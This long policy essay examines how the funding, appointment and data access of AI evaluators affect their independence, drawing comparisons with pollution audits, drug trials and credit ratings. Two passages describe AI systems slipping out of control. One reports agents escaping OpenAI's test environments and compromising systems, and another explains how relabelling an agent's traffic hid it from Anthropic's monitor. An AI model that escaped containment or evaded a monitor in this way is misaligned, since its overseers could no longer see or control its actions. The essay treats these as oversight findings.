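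Auditors reported that 93% of those plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. If the back-checks were right, at least 56% of the reports of compliance were false. A regulator who already knew that 59% of plants were over the limit would have learned almost nothing from those reports. The auditors also recorded some very clean plants as just under the limit, perhaps because making up a figure was cheaper than measuring.

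Across all pollutants, auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some false reporting continued. Of their particle readings, 39% were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because several audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them.

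About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at those in the comparison group. J-PAL, the research network to which the team belongs, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard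 deviations.

Nobody knows how much of this improvement came from the funding, because Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package. They had too few plants to test each one separately. *Outsider Oversight* summarises the result as greater accuracy when a common pool paid the auditors, which credits the pool with the effect of the whole package.

There are some hints about the effects of the other parts. When the accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution at the plants under the new arrangement rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. Auditors at plants under the old arrangement also seem to have reported more accurately after a recent back-check. Central payment alone would probably have achieved little. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win work, and unchecked auditors could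 have kept the higher fee without measuring anything.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed price for the audit, and software picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors can decide who audits whom. The polluter still pays but cannot use the money to find a more lenient auditor. J-PAL gives no figures for how accurate audits are under the statewide scheme. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the gains might shrink over time, for example if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

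The whole package would be hard to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could repeat a measurement at the same chimney ten days later. A second AI monitor might define an incident differently, and the developer might have changed the model in the meantime. Accuracy bonuses also need an agreed measure of accuracy, and the practitioners NIST consulted said such measures were often missing.

### Sponsored trials and paid-for ratings

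Medicine has far more studies of funding, but they compare research that companies chose to sponsor with research that they did not. The most thorough summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies by source of funding.

Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 60% of other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias enters through how the conclusions are worded.

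The usual checks on method did not reveal the problem. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on patient allocation and selective reporting, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment). Lundh and colleagues conclude that standard assessments miss an industry bias. A company can, for instance, choose a weak rival drug and then run a flawless trial. But some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because companies have good reason to pay for large trials of products they already expect to succeed.

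The review is much less informative about whether sponsors' studies play down harm, which is the more relevant question for a monitoring body. Its estimate for results on harms is based on four papers, and sponsorship could plausibly do anything from reducing favourable results by 36% to nearly tripling them.

Mixed funding may help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those that also had other funders. These were the most-cited trials, however, and perhaps doctors cite successes more. The effect of a financial interest is also not always detectable. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019), in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, looked at reviews that pool earlier studies and could not tell whether conflicts of interest were associated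 with different results. They still advise readers to treat the conclusions of conflicted reviews with scepticism.

Credit ratings offer a closer comparison, because different raters can judge the same company. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Honest differences in method do not easily explain this pattern, since they should not grow with the value of the client. In another 2011 study, Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

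In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to be paid upfront for their ratings. This would give an agency less reason to inflate a rating to collect its fee, but the agency would still want the client to return.

### Who can cut the money, and who picks the monitor

These cases suggest asking who chose an AI monitor and who can cut off its funding after an unwelcome finding. The table compares six arrangements.

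| Funding model | Who can cut the money | Who picks the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | The developer | The developer |
| Unpaid work with free computing | The developer, for the computing; other funders, for salaries | The developer, by deciding whom to let in |
| Philanthropy | The donors | The donors, though the developer may still control access |
| Pooled industry levy | Contributors if it is voluntary; lawmakers if it is compulsory | The fund |
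| State appropriation | The legislature or government | A government agency |
| Equal funding by opposed parties | Either party, for its share | Committees independent of both |

A developer that pays its monitor, as Anthropic pays Accenture, controls both the fee and other things the monitor needs. A monitor that works unpaid still depends on the developer for those other things. Computing time, for example, is expensive, and a developer that provides it can stop doing so. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the company sets the terms whether it invites evaluators or hires them, and that evaluators have complained of limited access and very short deadlines.

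Philanthropic funding leaves the decision to donors. AVERI is a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, set up to press for independent audits of AI companies. Its funders, which Fortune (2026) listed in January, include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage argues that these employees know where the problems are and want more accountability. He also thinks insurers might push companies into audits, so the AI Underwriting Company, which is in the insurance business, could gain if AVERI succeeds.

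*Signals in the Noise* treats philanthropic money as a way to start building independent monitoring immediately. Koivula and Tlaie think such money is too unpredictable and too small to support the field for long. They propose that the leading developers each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Companies investing between $19 billion and $100 billion would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would provide the first money, and nothing in the proposal would stop a disappointed company from leaving.

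Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board over six years, so it could not take the money back after a decision it disliked. But the board depends on Meta for any further money, so the trust protects it only until the funding has to be renewed.

Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory levy for this reason. Under their plan, a fund administrator would collect fees from AI companies, invite licensed evaluators to bid, and assign the work through a committee. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work. It would not pay them for favourable results or for finding more failures. The ban on paying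 for failures addresses the suspicion that monitors profit from alarm, which most proposals for AI audits overlook. The plan also sets aside money for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. Kalkar and her colleagues belong to organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, so they also have an interest in such a fund.

Levies like this exist elsewhere. American public companies must pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) points to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers with a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. He proposes a similar body for AI, supervised by the government, whose board would include independent directors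 and a representative of every member company.

Kalkar and colleagues would give companies no role in governing their fund. Whether companies have such a role matters more in AI than in finance, because FINRA has over 3,000 member firms while Thomas expects an AI body to have about a dozen, each with great political influence. Thomas accepts that this concentrates power, but he argues that a few companies would also be easier for the public and the government to watch. A levy tied to AI spending has another drawback, whoever runs it, because the monitors' income would rise and fall with the industry's.

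Government funding frees a monitor from relying on the companies, but the monitor then depends on the government. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect the body that licenses evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. A steady budget would not fully answer the suspicion that politicians steer the monitor, because an order could change the Census Bureau's question about AI, as one did, without affecting the bureau's funding.

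The Health Effects Institute is an American research organisation that studies air pollution. To guard against political and commercial pressure, it has traditionally drawn its core budget equally from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates vehicle emissions, and the motor vehicle industry, which has to comply. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, each independently of the funders and of the other. The institute is best known for reanalysing disputed studies that linked air pollution to deaths.

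The joint arrangement is still in place. HigherGov, a database of US government awards, lists a grant that pays the EPA's contribution to the Health Effects Institute's plan for 2025 to 2030, and the institute says it is working under that plan.

If two sides fund a monitor equally, a finding slanted to please one would antagonise the other. Either side could still withdraw, but if it did so over an unwelcome result, its reason would be obvious. This works only if the funders want different answers. AI developers and a national government would not meet that condition if they had become allies, as Birhane and colleagues think they have. Developers and groups that want AI development to slow down would come closer. But there are more than two factions, and a monitor with two opposed funders could still overlook a harm that neither cared about.

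### Whether a charity in between removes the conflict

In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. One condition was that the evaluators be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026) responded in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* with an interactive map of the links between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the forum's members.

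A simplified version of the map shows the pattern Bak-Coleman objects to. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund organisations that evaluate the companies, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator were called "Cleaner Futures". He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He doubts that having a non-profit between a donor and an evaluator is enough to pass this test.

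Funding through a charity gives an evaluator some protection, because a developer cannot choose who receives the charity's grants or cancel one over a report it dislikes. A charity with many donors can also risk offending any one of them. But if one donor supplies most of the money, the evaluator's managers will know whose support they need, even if the donor never contacts them. Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That removes the prospect of personal profit, but if the charity holds the shares, its ability to make grants depends on the value of the company being evaluated.

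Funders' influence over which questions get studied is probably the hardest kind to remove. A charity that worries about catastrophe can fund honest research on it for years and leave everyday harms unexamined. Kalkar and colleagues make a similar complaint about current plans for verifying AI, which they think focus on catastrophic risk in the most advanced models and neglect the systems that schools and employers use. Donors' priorities could help produce such a gap without anyone altering a result.

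The comparison with oil is less convincing about the direction of any bias. An oil company that paid for climate research would presumably hope for reassuring findings, whereas the donors on Bak-Coleman's map support organisations that often warn about AI, and those warnings could lower the value of the donors' investments. He gives no example of a donor changing an evaluation, and he says his concern is the structure and how the public perceives it, whatever individuals intend. The map is good evidence that many evaluators share donors and staff with the industry, but it does little to show that their published results are wrong.

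The work on credit ratings suggests a way to test whether funding from a charity removes the conflict of interest. Researchers could compare reports on the same AI system by evaluators with different ties to its developer, and see whether the reports diverge more when a donor has more at stake. Until someone does this, the safest assumption is that funding from a charity reduces the conflict but does not remove it.

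### Verification organisations that developers hire

The argument over funding has become urgent because American lawmakers have taken up the idea of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the state to check whether AI systems meet certain standards. Fathom, the non-profit that has promoted the idea most, makes its case in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under its proposal, government would set the outcomes it wants, licensed experts would compete to verify them, and AI companies would opt in to earn public trust and a clearer legal position.

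Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than its developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date, whereas competing private experts could keep their standards current. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom writer compares verification to an independent crash test and argues that laws requiring companies only to publish their safety plans let them judge their own safety. In Fathom's own polling, which Kalkar and colleagues cite, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea.

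Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), and Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed by a licensed IVO every six months. Accounts of California's SB 813 conflict. Kalkar and colleagues, writing in November, report that it passed in September and set up a licensing scheme that no company has to use, while the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, wrote that it had failed. They may be describing different versions, since the institute's would have protected verified developers from some lawsuits.

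LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under these schemes. A verifier that wanted more business would then have a reason to be lenient. Supporters can answer that a lenient verifier might lose its licence. But Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate that the regulator could withdraw, and 29% of the readings at plants under the old arrangement were still falsely reported as compliant. Competition had mainly driven the price of an audit below the cost of doing it.

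Reputation may matter more if AI evaluators are few and well known. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to work better in markets with few auditors. But they add that even in very concentrated American markets, reporting has not stayed reliable without regulatory oversight.

Supporters of IVOs sometimes cite financial auditing as a model. A commentary in Fortune (2026) backing the FRONTIER Act observes that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But they do hire and pay their auditors, as Enron did. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

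The Institute for Law and AI would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a risk would pay for the mistake, so it would have a strong reason to assess the developer accurately. That reason weakens where the possible damage exceeds what insurers can cover. Thomas notes that private insurers of nuclear plants offer policies of only $500 million, with the government providing further cover, and that insurers of computer systems failed for years to reduce their clients' risks. An insurer also doesn't need to publish what it learns, and has little reason to look for harms spread too thinly for anyone to sue over. Insurance might therefore make a developer more careful without giving the public a monitoring body.

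Lawmakers could keep licensed private verifiers but stop developers from choosing among them, by combining the licences with a compulsory fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose. A verifier would then have little to gain from pleasing the company it assessed and more to gain from pleasing the committee that assigned the work, so how that committee is appointed would matter a great deal.

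## Who appoints the monitors and what conflicts are allowed

Developers still choose most of their own outside assessors. Anthropic, for example, signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It works with METR, Accenture and now SecureBio, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund assessors, but someone would still have to choose who runs the clearinghouse.

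### Selection, terms and dismissal

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, has five members. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, a year longer than the president's. No more than three may belong to the same party, and at least three must have technical qualifications in a relevant field. By law the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump still dismissed one in 2025.

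Embedded assessors have no such protection. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators' access would be permanent. But the promise does not protect any particular evaluator, so Anthropic could replace METR with a more lenient organisation and still keep it.

A fixed term would help if the developer could end it early only for a stated cause, such as a leak of trade secrets. The assessor might still soften its last reports in the hope of a second term. A single non-renewable term would remove that hope, but the assessor would have to leave just when it had learned how the company works. American rules on financial audits are a compromise. The partner who leads an audit must hand over after five years, but the firm may stay.

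The same rules cover staff who leave to join a client. If a company's new finance chief worked on its audit for the audit firm within the past year, the whole firm must give up the audit. This cooling-off period gives firms a financial reason to stop their staff from using audits to seek jobs with clients.

### What AEF-1 requires

The most detailed rules for AI evaluators are in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for calling a third-party evaluation independent. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists AEF-1 among the projects its staff contributed to, so METR helped write the rules readers now judge it by.

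AEF-1 has separate tests for control, ownership and employment. The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The evaluator also has a general duty to disclose other potential conflicts, and must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

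The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets further conditions for embedded evaluators. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. Accenture, one of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, seems to fail the condition on other business, because in December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients.

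The letter also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 did not clearly meet that condition. METR (2026) disclosed that it wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could then "review and edit the text", and that METR approved the final version. METR could have withheld its approval, but readers cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

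### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman published his first essay on the forum's links to industry, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. In a second essay, written in December 2026, he argued that the standard has large gaps. He notes that it runs to about 19 pages, while the policy that medical journal editors use takes about one. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, although medicine has studied conflicts of interest for decades.

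His first objection is to the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is holding a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, and the team still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment.
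- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and appears as a contributor in its published safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a report for the non-profit evaluator Transluce that assessed GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job.

The METR job talks are a weaker example of concealment than the others because METR disclosed them itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is Bak-Coleman's source. METR told readers more than the checklist required. But the evaluator still had a reason to please a possible employer, and someone who read only the checklist would not have known about it.

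Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but allows the work to go ahead. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. An assessor that wanted to please an investor competing with OpenAI would have a reason to judge OpenAI too harshly, whereas most critics of evaluators worry about leniency.

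The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the experts who write their treatment guidelines. Ties to the maker of a competing drug or device count as relevant, and an expert with such ties may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. The forum's open letter partly closes the gap in AEF-1 by saying that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded assessor, but a minority stake like Anthropic's would probably still be allowed.

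AEF-1 covers shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister and takes funding from a charity belonging to their father, who also invested in the developer. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal either tie. American audit rules cover more relatives for jobs, so an auditor cannot work on a company's accounts if their parent, adult child, brother or sister holds a senior finance post there. Gyges adds that an accountant would generally count as conflicted after living with or dating the people under audit, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under such a standard.

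His remaining objections are that donors have undisclosed stakes and that evaluators hope to be invited back. The organisation shares these interests with its staff, so replacing an employee doesn't address either objection. The developer would have to give up some of its power to choose evaluators to remove their hope of another invitation.

Bak-Coleman's examples show that AEF-1 misses ties that many journals would expect authors to report. They do not show that any of these people changed a finding. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts might cover several of the ties, but it leaves each evaluator to decide what counts. AEF-1 could easily require evaluators to disclose past jobs and consulting from the previous four years and, separately, any job talks, which would leave much less to their judgement.

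### How evaluators' own policies differ

Evaluators disagree about which funding compromises their independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. Apollo Research, which also tests advanced models, generally asks for a fair market price and argues that AI evaluators should be paid, as evaluators in established industries are. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows paid work and donations from developers' employees, provided Transluce discloses them.

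| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for evaluations | None from AI companies | Allowed, but none by November 2026 | Generally expected, never dependent on the result |
| Other money | No donations from frontier developers' employees | Employees' donations allowed | No other grants or investments from companies it evaluates |
| Staff with a financial interest | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Must stay out of evaluations of that developer if the interest is significant | Must stay out of that evaluation |

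In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Few organisations publish such figures, which let critics argue about specifics. But Transluce's policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so the 32% would exclude a donation from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with a large shareholding.

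Each policy also leaves some dependence in place. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include financial and operational independence from the company they evaluate. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, because Anthropic decides what METR's embedded team can see, and Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's November report.

Disclosure is the mildest remedy in these policies, and there is some evidence that it can make bias worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high exaggerated further when they had to disclose how they were paid, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. The advisers may have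 felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. The effect may be smaller for professional evaluators, who have reputations to protect and publish evidence that others can examine. Recusal (keeping a conflicted person out of a particular evaluation) does not depend on readers correcting for bias.

### Whether strict rules would exclude the experts

The main argument against strict bars on conflicts of interest is that few people understand frontier AI systems, and many of those who do learned about them at AI companies. In its conditions for evaluators, Anthropic lists expertise, including knowledge of how an evaluation can go wrong, before independence. Bak-Coleman sees a revolving door between AI companies and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a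 grant-making organisation. An evaluator hiring staff might consider such a career relevant experience.

The details of a conflict-of-interest rule determine how many people it excludes. Suppose an evaluator has ten qualified staff, including three who left OpenAI and two who left Anthropic within the past four years. If it bars former employees from evaluating their old company, seven people can assess OpenAI and eight can assess Anthropic. If it also counts ties to competitors, only five can assess either. The stricter rule might be worth the lost staff when it excludes people who still own shares. However, they could also remove that conflict by selling the shares, while former employees have no way to remove a conflict that comes from a past job.

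Studies of US drug advisory committees provide some evidence on how much excluding members with conflicts of interest changes the outcome. In a 2006 *JAMA* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of the Food and Drug Administration's committees. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict in 73% of meetings, but only 1% of members were recused. Excluding the votes of conflicted members would have made most results less favourable to the drug under review, but would not have changed which side had the majority. In a 2014 study of the same committees, Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with ties only to the drug's maker tended to favour that company, while members who also had ties to its competitors did not.

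These results suggest that a large committee can tolerate a few members with conflicts of interest, but an AI evaluation team is usually much smaller. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One person hoping for a job at Anthropic could have shaped a large part of that work.

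The cardiologists' rule avoids much of the supposed trade-off between skill and independence. Recent employees of a developer could explain its systems, suggest tests and point out misunderstandings, while people without ties to the developer would decide what the evidence showed and write the conclusions. This would cost more, because the second group would need enough knowledge to challenge the first. The rule would probably exclude few people from the work as a whole.

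### Disputes over the UN panel and the Coalition for Health AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or institution. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

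On 21 September 2026 the panel published a brief on AI agents that had broken out of OpenAI's test environments and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts.

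Nationality limits do little about this problem, since forty experts from forty countries could all receive grants from the same few foundations. An acknowledgement does not settle it either, because readers would need to know which members had which ties and whether those members helped write the brief. The brief's alarming conclusion does little to suggest that the panel was protecting OpenAI, but it would not reassure anyone who suspects exaggeration.

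The US Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies, planned a network of laboratories to check medical AI. In 2024 Republican members of Congress objected that large companies and hospital systems could end up judging the products of smaller competitors. CHAI has answered that its members also include start-ups, and that its laboratories would have to disclose conflicts of interest with the developers whose products they test.

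CHAI also planned a public registry in which hospitals would report how well AI systems perform after purchase. Its eleven founding members include the Cleveland Clinic, Kaiser Permanente and Stanford Medicine, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. Working groups from these health systems were choosing the measures that everyone would report. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said hospitals had nowhere to compare results on common terms. The coalition expected some of its laboratories to help hospitals with fewer resources.

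Large hospitals have the data and staff to get a registry started, and smaller ones would benefit from the results. But the large hospitals that start it could unintentionally choose measures that only large hospitals can afford to collect. Disclosing a laboratory's financial ties would not reveal this advantage. Giving small hospitals and new companies votes on the measures would address it more directly.

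### Balance between factions

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of committees that advise the government to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The act does not list the relevant points of view, so the agency that sets up a committee largely decides what balance means. Judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the rule, but in 2020 a federal judge enforced it against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement.

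The safety board's party limit is easier to apply, because anyone can count Democrats and Republicans. It would work less well for AI because opinions about AI do not closely follow party lines. A board with three Republicans and two Democrats might contain nobody who distrusted the developers, or nobody who distrusted the people warning about them.

The voting rule largely determines whether partisan balance leads to deadlock. The safety board has five seats and decides by majority, so it can always reach a decision when all five members vote. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, no more than three for either party, and needs four votes for most important actions, so it cannot take those actions when its members split evenly by party.

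If a monitoring body needed both sides' consent to raise an alarm, members who opposed the alarm could block it by withholding their votes. An alarm that both sides approved would be very persuasive, because people with strong reasons to object would have agreed to it. The body could keep much of this benefit by deciding by majority and publishing each member's vote and reasons. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter similarly calls for companies to embed several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ.

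Reserving seats for factions has another drawback. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* warns that a "perfectly balanced nose count" can get in the way of finding independent thinkers who understand more than one side. The company, which sells evaluations by experts, names its experts publicly and argues that they will resist pressure to protect their reputations. That is plausible for experts known for careful work, but someone known mainly for a position on AI may protect their reputation by refusing to change that position. A member who owes their seat to a faction could also lose it by agreeing with the other side.

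Commercial arbitration has a way to choose arbitrators without assigning seats to factions. Both parties receive the same list of candidates, cross out those they object to and rank the rest, so the arbitrator is someone both can accept. Developers and their critics could choose the members of a monitoring body this way, but each side might cross out everyone who has published a clear opinion, which would exclude many of the people who know most about these systems.

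## Access to the developer's data

Even if both sides accept a monitoring body's members, the body needs access to the evidence, and developers hold much of it. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish upstream information, about how a company built and tested a model, from downstream information, about what happens when people use it. Developers hold the upstream information and have sometimes withheld it. Much of the downstream information is with the organisations that deploy and use the systems, and often nobody collects it.

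Public records are a poor substitute for a developer's own data, as self-driving cars show. American regulators collect crash reports, but these don't show how far each company's cars drove, and a company whose cars drive more will usually have more crashes. Researchers with access to Waymo's mileage could calculate a crash rate over 7.14 million miles without a human driver and compare it with the rate for human drivers. But Waymo held the mileage records and also had an interest in the result. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use this case to show how access and independence can conflict. They do not dismiss analyses by operators, but they want the methods to be open and outsiders to repeat the work where possible.

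Testing a finished AI model from outside has similar limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

A monitor can therefore work without the developer's data and know less, or get access on the developer's terms. A developer that grants access voluntarily can also choose when to grant it. Suppose 30 of 100 AI systems cause harm, and developers' own tests correctly classify 90% of the harmful systems and 90% of the harmless ones. If developers invite a monitor only after a clean internal test, the monitor will examine 66 systems, of which three are harmful. Even if all its reports are accurate, a reader who took those systems as typical would put the rate of harm at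 4.5% instead of 30%.

### What the monitor may see

A data access agreement is the contract or legal rule that sets what data a monitor may see, on what terms, and what it may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that in AI these are usually one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Unless the parties publish the agreement, a suspicious reader can check very little of what follows.

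The scope clause lists the systems, records and staff that the monitor can access. This access matters because some faults are visible only from inside. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it. Someone who had read only Anthropic's documents would probably have missed this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a developer give a specific reason whenever it refuses further access. Readers can also use the scope clause to check whether the developer is claiming too much. For instance, a review of one training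 run cannot support a claim that outsiders have checked all of a company's models.

Establishing that the data are complete is harder. The monitor could hold conversations with the AI system through ordinary accounts and then look for them in the records the developer supplies. If those records left out 5% of conversations at random, 60 planted conversations would all appear in them less than 5% of the time. A reader could check how many conversations the monitor planted and how many it found. But the test works poorly if the developer can recognise the planted accounts, or if the users missing from the records differ from the people the monitor imitated. Charnock and colleagues suggest comparing documents with what staff say and with direct tests of the systems. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think auditors cannot yet rule out serious deception by a company.

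A third clause should require the developer to tell the monitor when it changes the product. After METR reported a bug that left some of Anthropic's agents unwatched, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, which shows how quickly a finding can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A reader could then check whether a finding still holds by comparing the model version in the report with the developer's public release notes. Changes that the developer doesn't announce are a bigger problem, since the monitor has to rely on the developer to report them.

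A public log of refused requests would show what data the monitor tried to get and could not. It should include dates, because a developer can defeat a request in a six-week review by taking six weeks to answer. It should also include both sides' reasons. Otherwise a monitor that wanted to make a company look secretive could ask for irrelevant trade secrets and publish the refusals. With the reasons, readers could judge whether the refusals protected something sensitive or kept the monitor away from one particular risk.

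### What the monitor may publish

Users who confide in a chatbot have not agreed to let a monitor read their conversations, so any agreement to share them needs privacy rules. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) includes an agreement between a company and a university. The university must encrypt the data, log who has access to them and avoid anything that could reveal people's identities. It may not pass the data to anyone else without the company's written consent, and it must destroy every copy once the research has served its purpose.

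These are sensible protections, but the last two would also stop a critic from checking the results. An independent privacy auditor could inspect the access log, but nobody could repeat an analysis of data that no longer exist. A trusted third party could keep a sealed copy for a fixed period and open it only if someone formally disputed the findings.

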